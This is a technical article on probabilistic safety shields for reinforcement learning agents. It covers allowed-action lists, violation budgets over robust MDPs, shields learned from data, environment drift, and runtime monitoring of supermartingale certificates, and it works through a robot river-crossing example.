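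Their larger example was a simulated Earth-observing satellite with 35 actions, such as pointing at the sun or photographing a target. The model had 51,450 regions and took 17 hours to build, and computing the shield took less than five minutes. When actions were chosen at random, all 1,000 simulated satellites survived ten orbits with the shield, and all failed before completing ten orbits without it. But the formal safety requirement covered only the next two one-minute steps, so the guarantee does not explain why the satellites survived ten orbits. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety for all time, the algorithm found no safe action.

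### Lists that change during learning

The adaptive method of Brorholt and colleagues builds the interval MDP from the agent's own experience. The shield allows an action if some continuation keeps the probability of a violation within the next h steps at or below θ. If no action meets this condition, the shield falls back to allowing every action whose probability of staying safe is within κ of the best available.

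A pessimistic version uses the worst probabilities in the intervals, and an optimistic version uses the best. If an action's risk lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and θ is 0.2, the pessimistic version blocks the action and the optimistic version allows it. Heck and colleagues use the same names for shields that differ in what they assume about the agent's other choices.

Like the δ-shield, the θ rule does not bound the risk of a whole run. With θ = 0.09, the pessimistic version allows the ford because the robot can take the detour afterwards. It also allows the cut, whose own risk is 0.07, so the robot can take both. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the θ rule guarantees only that after each allowed action, some policy keeps the risk over the horizon within θ. The fallback does not keep this guarantee. It ensures only that the chosen action is at most κ worse than the safest one,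 which may itself be dangerous.

The training loop weakens the protection further. In 5 per cent of steps, the agent picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. Brorholt and colleagues added these random choices because a pessimistic shield treats an untried action like one known to be risky, so it may block a harmless action forever. The default intervals also have no PAC guarantee. An alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality divides the allowed error among the transitions but not among the repeated updates.

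The experiments use five environments with 202 to 2,000 states. They model an aircraft avoiding another plane, an ant walking around a predator, an agent crossing a field of sinkholes, a traveller choosing between two roads, and a craft flying near a gravity well. By default, θ is 0.05, κ is 0.01, the horizon is 100 steps, and the program recomputes the pessimistic shield every 1,000 episodes. The table gives the reward of the final policy and its probability of an unsafe episode, averaged over 100 repetitions.

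| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.72; 7.0% |
| antlion | −10.74; 9.7% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 57.05; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| crossroads | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% |
| gravity | −2.32; 0.0% | 8.27; 3.9% | 12.92; 8.2% |

With the default settings, the risk exceeded 5 per cent only in the aircraft environment, where the shield relied mostly on the fallback. The other plane moves at random, and its behaviour takes a lot of data to learn. Frequent updates made the final policy less safe in three environments and safer in one, so no update interval is best in general.

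The lookahead horizon had a larger effect. In the gravity environment, a lookahead of 6 steps gave a reward of 24.61, and 47.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe. A lookahead of 200 steps gave a reward of 1.24, and 1.5 per cent were unsafe. At the crossroads, the agent follows the road it chooses for 100 steps. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, it took the more rewarding road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

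In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. This is encouraging for a method that starts without data, although the evidence comes from five small models. Pessimism did not always help. In the aircraft environment, the pessimistic shield kept the agent on a mediocre route it had already explored, because the intervals for the alternatives were still wide.

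### Actions that preserve a safe region

If no available action can lead out of the safe region, the shield has nothing to block. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, try to build a set of actions with this property for a quadcopter that has to reach a point and hover there. Each action selects one of a finite number of settings for a conventional feedback controller, which in turn controls the rotors. A setting consists of 14 gains, which determine how strongly the controller reacts to errors in position, speed and other quantities.

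A region X is forward invariant if the system never leaves it once inside. If every setting takes every state in X to a state in X, then any sequence of settings keeps the quadcopter in X, so all policies are safe, including random exploration. This is the case of threshold zero, with the same list in every state of X. In an RMDP, the condition would have to hold for every transition function in 𝒫, whereas Tsai and colleagues use a deterministic model with a fixed mass.

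The proof does not quite establish the condition. For each setting, it constructs a Lyapunov function, a measure of the total error that falls whenever the error is large, and shows that the quadcopter stays inside an ellipsoid on which this function is small. But the ellipsoid depends on the setting, so when the agent switches settings, the quadcopter may be outside the new ellipsoid, a case the proof does not cover. A single Lyapunov function that works for all settings would close this gap. The training reward still includes large penalties for leaving the admissible region, which would be unnecessary if no policy could leave it.

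Tsai and colleagues simulated 40 ten-second flights with each of four policies and observed no violations. One policy chose settings at random and switched about 987 times per flight, compared with 27 for the trained policy, so it tested switching thoroughly. Its mean reward was −2,353, against −1,873 for the trained policy. However, after 40 flights without a violation, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on a policy's probability of violation per flight is still about 7 per cent.

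### Benefits and costs of action lists

The lists of allowed actions need only one bit for each state and action, and a learning algorithm can apply them by ignoring blocked actions. If the lists are secure, the agent can also safely change its policy during a run, which is not true of secure sets in general. Any combination of allowed actions is itself an allowed policy, so the original check already covers it.

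How much memory this saves depends on the model. In the experiments of Heck and colleagues, the memoryless shield for the power-management model took 26.5 megabytes, compared with 391.1 for the offline shield with memory. On the small drone grid, the memoryless shield took 193.9 megabytes and the one with memory took 228.6. In the corridor, the memoryless shield was slightly larger.

Restricting actions can exclude safe policies. No safe shield can allow every safe policy in every MDP, but lists often exclude more of them than a shield with memory does. For the timid agent in the corridor at a threshold of 0.1, the memoryless and classical shields each left 2 per cent of choices unchanged, while the offline shield left 41 per cent unchanged.

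Splitting states can recover some of the excluded policies. With two copies of s1, one for each way over the river, lists can allow the cut only after the bridge, as a shield with memory does. In larger models, the number of copies can grow exponentially with the length of the history. Splitting does not help Reed and Lahijanian's algorithm on the crossing. The cut's value is 0.07 in both copies, so the algorithm keeps the cut and still removes the ford.

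## Computing a secure set with a violation budget

Lists of allowed actions for the crossing have to block either the ford or the cut, although each is safe without the other. To allow both, a shield must track how much risk the robot has already taken. A violation budget does this with one number, the probability of a future violation that the agent is still allowed. The budget starts at p, and with each choice the agent divides it among the states it might reach next.

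### Budgets when the probabilities are known

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* develops this idea for MDPs with known safety-relevant probabilities. The shield is itself an MDP. Its states are pairs (s, y) of an original state and a budget, and it starts in the original initial state with budget p. In each state, the agent chooses a distribution over actions together with a budget for every possible next state, subject to two rules:

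- The expected next budget is at most y.
- Every next state s′ gets at least β(s′), an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from s′.

Earlier methods also added a number to the state, usually the safety cost accumulated so far. Unlike those methods, this one lets the agent decide how to divide the remaining violation budget.

The second rule requires an upper bound on the risk, but ordinary value iteration approaches the true risk from below. If it were stopped while s1 still had the value 0, the robot could take the ford and leave a budget of 0.005 for s1. Even the detour has a worst-case risk of 0.01, so no action in s1 would fit the budget. The paper therefore uses interval iteration, which approaches the true values from both below and above.

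Any reinforcement learning algorithm can learn in the larger MDP, but a neural network cannot easily output a distribution from a set that changes with the budget. Once the agent has fixed the next budgets, the first rule is a single linear inequality on the action probabilities, so each corner of the allowed set mixes at most two actions. The paper therefore has the network output two candidate actions. The program takes the first if it fits the budget on its own. If only the second does, the program mixes the two and gives the first as much probability as the budget permits. If neither does, it uses a weighted average of the corners.

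The experiments combine the shield with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, in six simulated environments with p between 0.001 and 0.05. In one of them, the agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty but may use the fast refill at most 20 times in 40 steps. The shielded agents stayed within the safety limits throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two standard methods for constrained MDPs. In two grids where the direct path leads over lava, the shielded agents learned much more slowly than unshielded PPO agents, which walked into the lava.

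### Extending the budget to an RMDP

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace the expected next budget with its worst case over the uncertainty sets. The construction has four parts:

1. **The bound.** Form the product of the RMDP and the automaton for the safety formula. Find a function β on its states that equals 1 in every violating state and satisfies Tβ ≤ β, where T is the robust Bellman operator. If β exceeds p in the initial state, this β gives no shield.
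2. **The memory.** Let the shield store a pair (q, y), the automaton's state and the current budget. At the start, y = p.
3. **The extra action.** Let the agent choose, along with each action a, a function v that assigns every product state (s′, q′) a budget between β(s′, q′) and 1. When the environment moves to s′ and the automaton to q′, the new budget is v(s′, q′).
4. **The inequality.** In state s with memory (q, y), allow exactly those distributions ρ over pairs (a, v) for which

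Σ ρ(a, v) · max Σ P(s′) v(s′, q′) ≤ y.

The outer sum is over the pairs (a, v), the maximum is over the distributions P in U(s, a), and the inner sum is over next states.

A function β is inductive if Tβ ≤ β. Every inductive function is an upper bound on the lowest worst-case risk in every state, so engineers can check a candidate bound by applying T once, regardless of how they found it.

Because of the maximum, concentrating risk in one place uses more of the budget than spreading it evenly. Suppose a process moves left or right, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Assigning a budget of 0.5 to each side uses 0.5 of the current budget. Assigning 1 to the left and 0 to the right uses 0.6, because the adversary then chooses the highest probability of moving left. If both probabilities were known to be 0.5, either assignment would use 0.5.

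### The budget on the crossing

The highest crash probabilities on the crossing are 0.06 for the ford, 0.01 for the bridge, 0.07 for the cut and 0.01 for the detour. We set β to the exact lowest worst-case risk in each state, which is 0.0199 in s0 and 0.01 in s1. The budget must be 1 for a crash and can be 0 at the goal.

If the robot takes the ford, the inequality becomes

0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × v(s1) ≤ 0.09,

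so at most 0.0319 remains for s1. There the robot may take the cut with probability c if

0.07c + 0.01(1 − c) ≤ 0.0319,

which gives c ≤ 0.365. If the robot takes the bridge, 0.01 + 0.99 × v(s1) ≤ 0.09 leaves about 0.0808. The cut needs only 0.07, so the robot may take it freely.

If the robot chooses its action in s0 by tossing a fair coin, it can assign s1 a different budget for each action. The table includes two such assignments.

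| Choice in s0 | Budget for s1 | Highest probability of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| ford | 0.0319 | 0.365 |
| bridge | 0.0808 | 1 |
| coin toss, favouring the ford | 0.0700 after the ford, 0.0447 after the bridge | 1 after the ford, 0.577 after the bridge |
| coin toss, favouring the bridge | 0.0433 after the ford, 0.0700 after the bridge | 0.555 after the ford, 1 after the bridge |

The robot cannot reserve 0.07 for both outcomes of the coin toss, because this would use 0.103 of a budget of 0.09. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues wrongly allows this policy. If the robot takes the ford in one run out of five, it can reserve 0.07 for both outcomes, because this uses 0.0886. Reed and Lahijanian's algorithm excludes this safe policy.

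The original shield for known probabilities gives s1 the same budget whichever action the robot draws. If the upper ends of the intervals were the exact probabilities, a fair coin toss would leave at most 0.0570 for s1, so the robot could take the cut with a probability of at most 0.78 after either crossing. The shield therefore excludes a robot that tosses a coin and then always takes the cut after the ford and the detour after the bridge, although its risk is only 0.073. This does not reduce the best achievable reward in the setting of *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where reward depends only on the states visited. The paper proves that, with an exact β, an optimal policy in the shield is also optimal among all safe policies.

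The robust shield counts each step against the budget at its worst-case probability, even if the true probability is lower. On the point estimates, a robot that takes the ford and then takes the cut with probability 0.365 crashes in 6.1 per cent of runs. The remaining 2.9 percentage points of the budget go unused because the true probabilities are unknown. The inequality also treats the uncertainty sets as independent. In the earlier example, where rain swells the river but binds the ground on the hill, taking the ford and then the cut is safe, but this shield would still limit the cut.

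### Why every allowed policy is safe

To prove soundness, let Yₙ be the budget after n steps, so that Y₀ = p. The inequality holds for the worst distribution in each uncertainty set, so it holds for whichever distribution the adversary picks. Given the history up to step n, the expected value of Yₙ₊₁ is therefore at most Yₙ, which makes the sequence a supermartingale. Averaging over all runs gives E[Yₙ] ≤ p for every n.

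Once a run has violated the formula, the automaton stays in a violating state, where β = 1 forces the budget to be 1. In all other runs the budget is at least 0. Therefore

Pr(violation within n steps) ≤ E[Yₙ] ≤ p.

This holds for every n, so the probability of a violation at any time is also at most p.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent picks its distributions, so a learning algorithm can change the policy during a run, as it can with secure action lists. If the robot takes the ford and then switches to "bridge then cut", its budget in s1 is still at most 0.0319, and the shield still limits the cut.

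Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is realizable, meaning that after any allowed sequence of choices, the agent can continue making allowed choices whatever the adversary does. The agent may not assign a next state a budget below its β, so the budget is always at least β in the current state. Since Tβ ≤ β, the agent can always take an action that attains the minimum in Tβ and assign each next state exactly its β. This theorem and the soundness theorem require only a finite model of the safety-relevant dynamics and an inductive β that is at most p in the initial state.

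### Leaving out what does not affect safety

In the Pacman environment, the agent collects coins and has to avoid a ghost. Each coin doubles the number of states, because it is either still there or not, but the coins have no influence on the ghost. A safety abstraction removes such features. It maps every state to an abstract state, and two states may share an abstract state only if they have

- the same labels,
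- the same available actions, and
- for every action, the same uncertainty set over the next abstract states.

Engineers compute β and the shield on the abstract model, while the agent sees the full state and can use it to earn reward. The full state space may be infinite, as long as the abstract one is finite. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the Pacman abstraction ignores the coins but still has more than 100,000 states.

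Soundness carries over to the full environment, but the shield may now exclude safe policies. Suppose the robot's battery is low in one run out of ten when it reaches s1. The battery affects neither the crash probabilities nor the available actions, so the abstraction leaves it out. The robot always takes the ford, then uses the cut if the battery is low and the detour if it is full. Its worst-case crash probability is

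0.06 + 0.94 × (0.1 × 0.07 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.075,

which is below 0.09. But the shield has a single budget for s1, and after the ford this is at most 0.0319. It therefore limits the cut to a probability of 0.365 even when the battery is low. The abstract model does not contain the probability of a low battery, so the shield has no way to know that the robot will rarely want the cut.

To rule out such cases, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the environment is conditionally deterministic with respect to the abstraction, meaning that the sequence of abstract states and actions so far is compatible with at most one sequence of full states. The battery violates this assumption because its charge is random and the abstraction hides it. Pacman's coins satisfy it if they always start in the same places, since Pacman's path then determines which ones are left. An abstraction that leaves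 nothing out always satisfies it.

### Allowing every safe policy

Under this assumption, a shield with an exact β can allow every safe policy. An agent following a safe policy declares a budget for each state it might reach next, equal to the worst-case risk of continuing with that policy from there. Each budget is at least β, because no policy has a lower worst-case risk than the safest one. Because the policy is safe, the budgets also satisfy the inequality at the start, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Since the shield is sound, it allows exactly the safe policies and so computes the largest secure set for the RMDP.

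In practice β is usually slightly too high. Let d be its largest error in any state and β₀ its value in the initial state. If β₀ < p, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that for every safe policy, the shield allows a policy whose return is nearly as high under every adversary. The loss is at most 2Bε if the undiscounted total reward always lies between −B and B, and at most 2Zε/(1 − γ) if rewards lie between −Z and Z and the discount factor γ is below 1, where

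ε = d / (d + p − β₀).

The proof raises every declared budget by d, so that none falls below β. This requires a starting budget of p + d, but the agent has only p. To make up for this, the agent chooses at random at the start, following the safest policy with probability ε and the original policy otherwise. The expected budget is then (1 − ε)(p + d) + εβ₀ = p.

If the values of β on the crossing were too high by 0.001, ε would be 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.09 − 0.0209), or about 0.014. The same error gives a larger ε when even the safest policy is close to the threshold. With β₀ = 0.089, ε would be 0.5.

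### Declaring risk in advance

The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues, despite seeming to contradict it, because of how the two papers define their terms. The theorem is that no shield can be both strongly safe and strongly permissive in every MDP. Heck and colleagues mention the 2025 budget shield only in passing, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not discuss the theorem.

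The example behind the impossibility theorem has two equally likely branches, on each of which the agent can jump into the bad state, and a threshold of 0.5. For the first step, the budget shield requires

0.5 × v(left) + 0.5 × v(right) ≤ 0.5.

An agent that plans to jump on the left declares a budget of 1 for the left and 0 for the right, and one that plans to jump on the right declares the reverse. The shield allows both declarations. An agent that plans to jump on both sides would have to declare a budget of 1 for each, which the shield rejects before the process has gone left or right.

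The shields of Heck and colleagues receive no such declaration, so on the left they cannot distinguish an agent that would have waited on the right from one that would have jumped. The budget shield can distinguish them, which prevents history mixing from combining the two safe policies into the unsafe one.

The theorems also differ in what a shield must allow. A strongly permissive shield leaves every safe policy unchanged, whereas the optimality theorem guarantees only that every safe policy has some declaration under which the shield allows it. Suppose an agent declares a budget of 0.5 for each side, then always jumps on the left and always waits on the right. Its total risk is 0.5, so its behaviour is safe. The shield still blocks the jump, because jumping causes a violation with probability 1, which exceeds the budget of 0.5. The shield is therefore not strongly permissive, since it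 interferes with a safe agent whose declaration does not match its plan.

The shields of Heck and colleagues can supervise any agent, including one trained without knowledge of the shield, but a budget shield needs an agent that also outputs budgets, or a program that computes them from the agent's policy. During learning, poorly chosen budgets can rule out good behaviour, so the agent has to learn where to allocate its risk as well as what to do.

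### Shields for a learned model

When the uncertainty sets come from data, the shield's guarantee holds with the confidence of the learned RMDP, for all allowed policies at once.

The allowed policies may earn less than the best safe policy for the true environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues separate three sources of lost return:

- **An inexact bound.** The computed β may lie above the exact one for the learned RMDP. This contributes a term ε_β of the same form as ε above.
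- **Model error.** The learned sets contain distributions other than the true one. Let η be the largest total variation distance between them, meaning the greatest difference in the probability they give to any set of next states.
- **Switching to a safe policy.** For discounted rewards, the proof follows the desired policy for T steps and then switches to one that is safest in the learned RMDP. This costs at most a term γᵀ.

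For discounted rewards, the combined bound on the loss is 2Zε_T/(1 − γ), where ε_T is the smallest value over all T of

ε_β + γᵀ + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ).

Here κ is how far some policy's worst-case risk lies below p, and Δ is the largest difference between the lowest achievable risks in the learned and true models. A longer T reduces the loss from switching but lets model error accumulate over more steps.

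As the data grow, the intervals shrink and the model error disappears, but the bound is weak at realistic sample sizes. Suppose γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.07. After 20,000 trips through the ford with 4 per cent crashes, the Clopper-Pearson interval extends about 0.0035 to either side of the estimate, so η is at least that large. Even if ε_β and Δ are 0, ε_T is about 0.97. At ε_T = 1 the bound would be vacuous, because the returns of any two policies differ by at most 2Z/(1 − γ) anyway.

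For undiscounted rewards, there is no switching term, and the model error contributes

ηH / (κ + ηH),

where H bounds the expected number of steps until the run has either violated the formula or can no longer do so. This part of the theorem also requires a finite environment and a learned RMDP in which every possible transition has a positive lower bound. The proof covers only random mixtures of deterministic policies on the product, but for undiscounted total reward some such mixture is optimal under standard conditions.

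The result depends heavily on H. On the crossing, every run ends within two steps. With H = 2 and the same η for every action, the term is 0.007/0.077, or about 0.09, provided that the intervals exclude 0. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' general formula for H divides the number of product states by a minimum probability raised to the power of that number. For ten product states and a minimum probability of 0.1, it gives 100 billion steps, which again makes the bound uninformative. Engineers who want a useful bound have to find a smaller H for their own model. Otherwise, they need experiments to find out how much reward they are giving up.

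### Experiments with learned shields

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran experiments on two variants each of the media-streaming, bomb-grid and Pacman environments. For each state and action of the abstract model, they drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator and built shields with an overall confidence of 0.95. They then trained agents using PPO with four kinds of shield, and used a heuristic to help choose the budgets.

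| Shield | Built from | Guarantee for the true environment |
|---|---|---|
| known MDP | exact probabilities | holds without a confidence level |
| point estimates | observed frequencies | none |
| robust, known graph | intervals and a list of possible transitions | holds with confidence 0.95 |
| robust, unknown graph | intervals and a minimum transition probability | holds with confidence 0.95 if the minimum is right |

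The shield built from point estimates often failed to reach the required level of safety, while both robust shields reached it whenever they could be built. With little data, the robust shields kept the agents well above that level but reduced their reward. As the number of samples grew, the agents' rewards approached those obtained with the shield that uses exact probabilities.

In some cases there was too little data to build a robust shield. In the slippery variant of Pacman, the intervals from small samples were so wide that even the safest policy exceeded the threshold in the worst case. The same can happen on the crossing. With the earlier error allowance of 0.0125 per action, the robot needs at least 108 trips over the bridge and 108 along the detour, all without a crash, before the worst case for "bridge then detour" falls below 0.09. With less data, the engineers cannot certify that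 route, however safe it is.

An unknown graph requires still more data, because the shield must first rule out transitions that never occurred. In a grid of 225 cells with four actions, the error allowance must cover 225 × 225 × 4 = 202,500 possible transitions. If the minimum transition probability is 0.03, an action that has always led to the same cell needs 523 samples before the shield can exclude every other cell.

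The safety measurements are coarse because they use only 15 evaluation episodes for each of three random seeds. After 15 episodes without a violation, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the violation probability is 18 per cent. Pooling the three seeds gives 45 episodes and a bound of 6.4 per cent, if the three trained policies are equally safe. The published curves average measurements taken during training, so each point may use more episodes, but those episodes come from only three training runs, during which the policies were changing.

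Confirming a violation probability of at most 0.01, the threshold for Pacman in the 2025 experiments, would take 299 consecutive episodes without a violation. Confirming 0.001, the threshold for media streaming, would take 2,995. The experiments can reveal a badly broken shield but can't confirm that a working one meets a strict threshold. For the robust shields, that assurance has to come from the soundness theorem and the confidence intervals.

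The small number of episodes also makes individual failures hard to interpret. A policy with a violation probability of exactly 0.05 has at least one violation in 15 episodes about 54 per cent of the time, and a single violation lowers the measured safety to 93 per cent. One such result would be weak evidence against point estimates. The stronger evidence is that the failures were frequent and concentrated at small to moderate sample sizes, where estimation errors are largest, while the robust shields passed the same test.

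Reed and Lahijanian's shield uses lists of allowed actions on an RMDP, but none of the other four shields does, so the experiments don't measure how much reward the budget adds. They also rely on a lot of simulator data. For the grid of 225 cells with four actions, 20,000 samples per cell and action amount to 18 million simulated steps. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which assumes the probabilities are known, training an agent on a grid of the same size took 100,000 steps.

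## When the environment changes

A secure set can take millions of samples to compute, so engineers need to know when they can keep using it after something changes. The basic argument takes one line. Suppose Π is secure for an RMDP with the set 𝒫 of transition functions, and the robot moves to an environment with transition function P′. If P′ belongs to 𝒫, then for every policy π in Π,

Pr(π reaches a bad state under P′) ≤ w(π) ≤ p.

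The new environment must have the same states, actions and bad states as the RMDP. The engineers don't have to know P′, retrain the robot or check any policy again. The same set also works for ten robots at ten different rivers, if the transition probabilities at all ten rivers lie within the intervals.

Collecting more data at one river narrows the learned interval, which makes it less likely to include another river's crash probability. After 1,000 trips with 40 crashes, the ford's interval was [0.0261, 0.0582], which includes a second river's crash probability of 0.05. After 20,000 trips with the same crash rate, the interval ends near 0.0435 and excludes 0.05.

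The crossing can change in four ways:

| Change | Example | Does the set stay secure? |
|---|---|---|
| new reward | the engineers reward low battery use instead of speed | yes, because the reward does not appear in w(π) |
| new fixed environment inside the sets | another river, where the ford's crash probability is 0.05 | yes, by the argument above |
| drift inside the sets | the cut's crash probability moves between 0.03 and 0.07 as the ground dries | yes, if the proof allows for changes during a run |
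| change that leaves the sets | a landslide raises the cut's crash probability to 0.12 | no guarantee |

### Static and dynamic adversaries

Iyengar distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A static adversary chooses one distribution from the uncertainty set for each state and action and must use it on every visit, which represents an environment with fixed but unknown probabilities. A dynamic adversary may choose a new distribution from the set at every step, which represents drift. Nilim and El Ghaoui independently introduced the same distinction as "time-stationary" and "time-varying" uncertainty.

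The two often give the same worst case. In their survey, Suilen and colleagues state this as a lemma for (s,a)-rectangular sets when both the agent and the adversary are memoryless. They add that the distinction matters only in models where a run can return to an earlier state. With interval sets and a memoryless policy, the adversary faces the same situation on every visit to a state, so the same distribution is the most harmful each time and the adversary gains nothing by changing it.

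A policy with memory can break this equality. Suppose a patrol robot passes the same gate twice, and the gate is open with probability x in [0.3, 0.7] on each visit. If the robot finds the gate open the first time and closed the second, it takes a path that always ends in a crash. Otherwise it does not crash. A static adversary must use one x for both visits, so the crash probability x(1 − x) is at most 0.25. A dynamic adversary can choose 0.7 for the first visit and 0.3 for the second, which raises the crash probability to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With a threshold of 0.3, the policy is safe in every fixed environment but not under drift. Engineers who expect drift therefore need to define w(π) as the worst case over dynamic adversaries.

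Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this for their robust shield, whose adversary may choose a new transition function after every history. Any sequence of transition functions P₀, P₁, P₂, … from 𝒫 is such an adversary, because it uses Pₜ after every history of t steps. A proof against all history-dependent adversaries therefore covers any change within the sets, whether slow or sudden. It also covers changes the robot causes, such as ground that loosens each time the robot crosses it.

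The proof also applies to each run separately, whatever happened in earlier runs. If the crossing's probabilities change every day but stay within their intervals, 1,000 runs still lead to at most 90 crashes on average. Lists of allowed actions have the same protection if engineers check them with robust value iteration, which lets the adversary choose again at every step. A shield with threshold zero is even more robust because it depends only on which transitions are possible. Changes in their probabilities can't make it unsafe unless a new transition appears.

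Drift also changes the case for rectangularity. In the earlier example, rain swells the river but binds the ground on the hill. Suppose there are only two kinds of weather:

| Weather | Ford | Cut | Ford, then cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry throughout | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.0886 |
| wet throughout | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.0882 |
| wet at the river, dry on the hill | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.1258 |

The survey calls a model with a finite list of possible environments a multi-environment MDP. The adversary picks one environment at the start and keeps it. If the first two rows are the environments, ford then cut is safe at p = 0.09. If the ground can dry while the robot is travelling from the river to the hill, the third row applies and the route is unsafe. The extra caution of the rectangular model is necessary when the weather can change during the run, but not otherwise.

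### Leaving the uncertainty sets

While the cut's crash probability stays in [0.03, 0.07], "bridge then cut" crashes with probability at most 0.0793. After a landslide raises it to 0.12, the probability can reach

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.12 = 0.1288.

The robot then crashes in up to 129 of 1,000 runs on average, instead of at most 90. The guarantee no longer holds, even though the policy, the shield and the proof have not changed.

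Some policies stay safe after such a change. "Bridge then detour" never uses the cut, and "bridge then cut" stays within the threshold until the cut's crash probability passes 0.0808. But the budget shield also allows the robot to take the ford and then the cut with probability 0.365, which uses the whole budget. Under that policy, any crash probability above 0.07 for the cut can break the threshold, and at 0.12 the overall crash probability can reach 0.107. A more permissive shield leaves less margin for unforeseen changes because it lets the agent take all the risk that the model permits.

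The damage also grows with the length of a run. The robot crosses the hill once, so an error of 0.05 adds at most 0.05 to its risk. But if a patrol robot's crash probability per step rises 0.001 above its bound, the increase alone can cause a crash in 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs.

Engineers can't learn of a change in the environment from data collected before it. The Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding intervals assume that all samples come from one fixed distribution, but after a change the samples come from two. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen et al., 2022) leaves PAC intervals out of its experiment on changing environments because the guarantees "lose all meaning" there.

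If the engineers add new data to the old, the interval can stay wrong for a long time. Suppose they recorded 1,000 trips over the cut before the landslide, 50 of which ended in a crash, and that 12 per cent of trips end in a crash afterwards. If they pool all the data, the interval will be narrow but will not contain 0.12 until they have recorded more than 6,000 further trips.

They can avoid this by widening the interval in advance. Using [0.03, 0.12] for the cut would lower the maximum probability with which the budget shield allows it from 1 to 0.643 after the bridge, and from 0.365 to 0.199 after the ford. These lower limits would restrict the robot every day, including days without a landslide. Alternatively, they can estimate the interval again after the change.

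### Robust anytime learning

Suilen, Parker and colleagues do this with intervals that gradually discount old data. Their program knows which transitions are possible and starts with an interval of [0.0001, 0.9999] for each uncertain one. It then repeats three steps:

1. Compute a robust policy for the current intervals, together with its worst-case value.
2. Explore with the policy that would be best under the most favourable probabilities in the intervals.
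3. Update the intervals with the new counts.

Engineers can stop at any time and use the latest robust policy, which is why the method is called "anytime" learning. Each interval has a strength, which is the number of samples it counts for. The strength is itself a range from n₁ to n₂. If an outcome occurs k times in N new trials, each end of its interval moves to

(n × old value + k) / (n + N).

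Normally n is the larger strength n₂, so the old interval carries more weight. If the new frequencies lie outside the old bounds (a "prior-data conflict"), the program uses the smaller strength n₁, so the new data count for more. The strengths grow with every sample, which would make the intervals harder and harder to change, so Suilen and colleagues cap the strengths for changing environments.

The cap makes a large difference after the landslide. In the table, the cut's interval starts at [0.03, 0.07], and 12 of every 100 new trips end in a crash. One column caps the strengths at 100 and 200, while the other has no cap and starts with n₁ = 1,000.

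| Trips since the landslide | Interval with the cap | Interval without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.0300, 0.0700] | [0.0300, 0.0700] |
| 100 | [0.0750, 0.0950] | [0.0382, 0.0745] |
| 200 | [0.0975, 0.1075] | [0.0450, 0.0783] |
| 300 | [0.1088, 0.1138] | [0.0508, 0.0815] |

A program that recomputes the worst case of "bridge then cut" returns a value above 0.09 once the upper end passes 0.0808. This happens after 100 trips with the cap and after 300 without it.

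But none of these intervals contains the true value of 0.12. Suilen and colleagues say their intervals can widen again after a conflict, but their update formula allows this only when there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, as on the cut, both ends always use the same strength, so every update narrows the interval, and a conflict narrows it faster. With the cap, each batch of 100 trips shrinks the width by at least a third even if nothing has changed. After ten batches the interval is less than 0.001 wide, while the crash frequency in a batch of 100 trips has a standard error of about 0.02. The interval has then become a point estimate from recent data, the kind of model that made earlier shields unsafe.

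The experiments test whether the method finds good policies again after a change, but not whether its intervals are right. In the main experiment, an agent must reach the end of a chain of 30 states. One action moves it forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends it back to the start. A second action reverses these probabilities, and a third makes both outcomes equally likely. Suilen and colleagues swapped the probabilities after between 100 and 100,000 runs, making the best action the worst. Over 100 repetitions, their method was the only one to find the optimal policy both before and after the swap, and lower caps on its priors made it adapt faster. The two methods it was compared with, point estimates and the UCRL2 algorithm, also had capped priors.

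The agent in this experiment minimises its number of steps, and a wrong action only delays it. It also explores at random in 20 per cent of its choices, which on the hill would mean taking the cut to see whether it had become dangerous. Suilen and colleagues do not prove a bound on how long the intervals stay wrong after a change.

### Detecting that a guarantee has failed

Engineers can test whether the old guarantee still holds instead of updating the model continuously. To do this, they can measure the violation budget, which is a supermartingale as long as the true probabilities lie in the uncertainty sets. If the observed budgets rise too often, the sets must be wrong.

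*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) develops a test of this kind for any safety proof that rests on a supermartingale, when engineers can observe the deployed system only as a black box. The monitor places imaginary bets against the proof and treats its winnings as evidence that the proof no longer holds. On the hill, it could start with a stake of 1 and bet that the cut's crash probability is 0.12 rather than at most 0.07. Each crash multiplies the stake by 0.12/0.07, or about 1.71, and each safe trip multiplies it by 0.88/0.93, or about 0.95. If the crash probability is at most 0.07, the expected stake never rises, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. The engineers can therefore raise an alarm at 20.

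If the crash probability has risen to 0.12, reaching 20 takes about 200 trips on average, even though this bet uses the exact new value. At that probability, "bridge then cut" crashes about 26 times in 200 runs, compared with the 18 that the threshold permits. A smaller change takes much longer to detect. If the new probability is 0.08, a monitor that bets on 0.08 needs about 4,000 trips. This delay does less harm, because "bridge then cut" is still within the threshold at 0.08.

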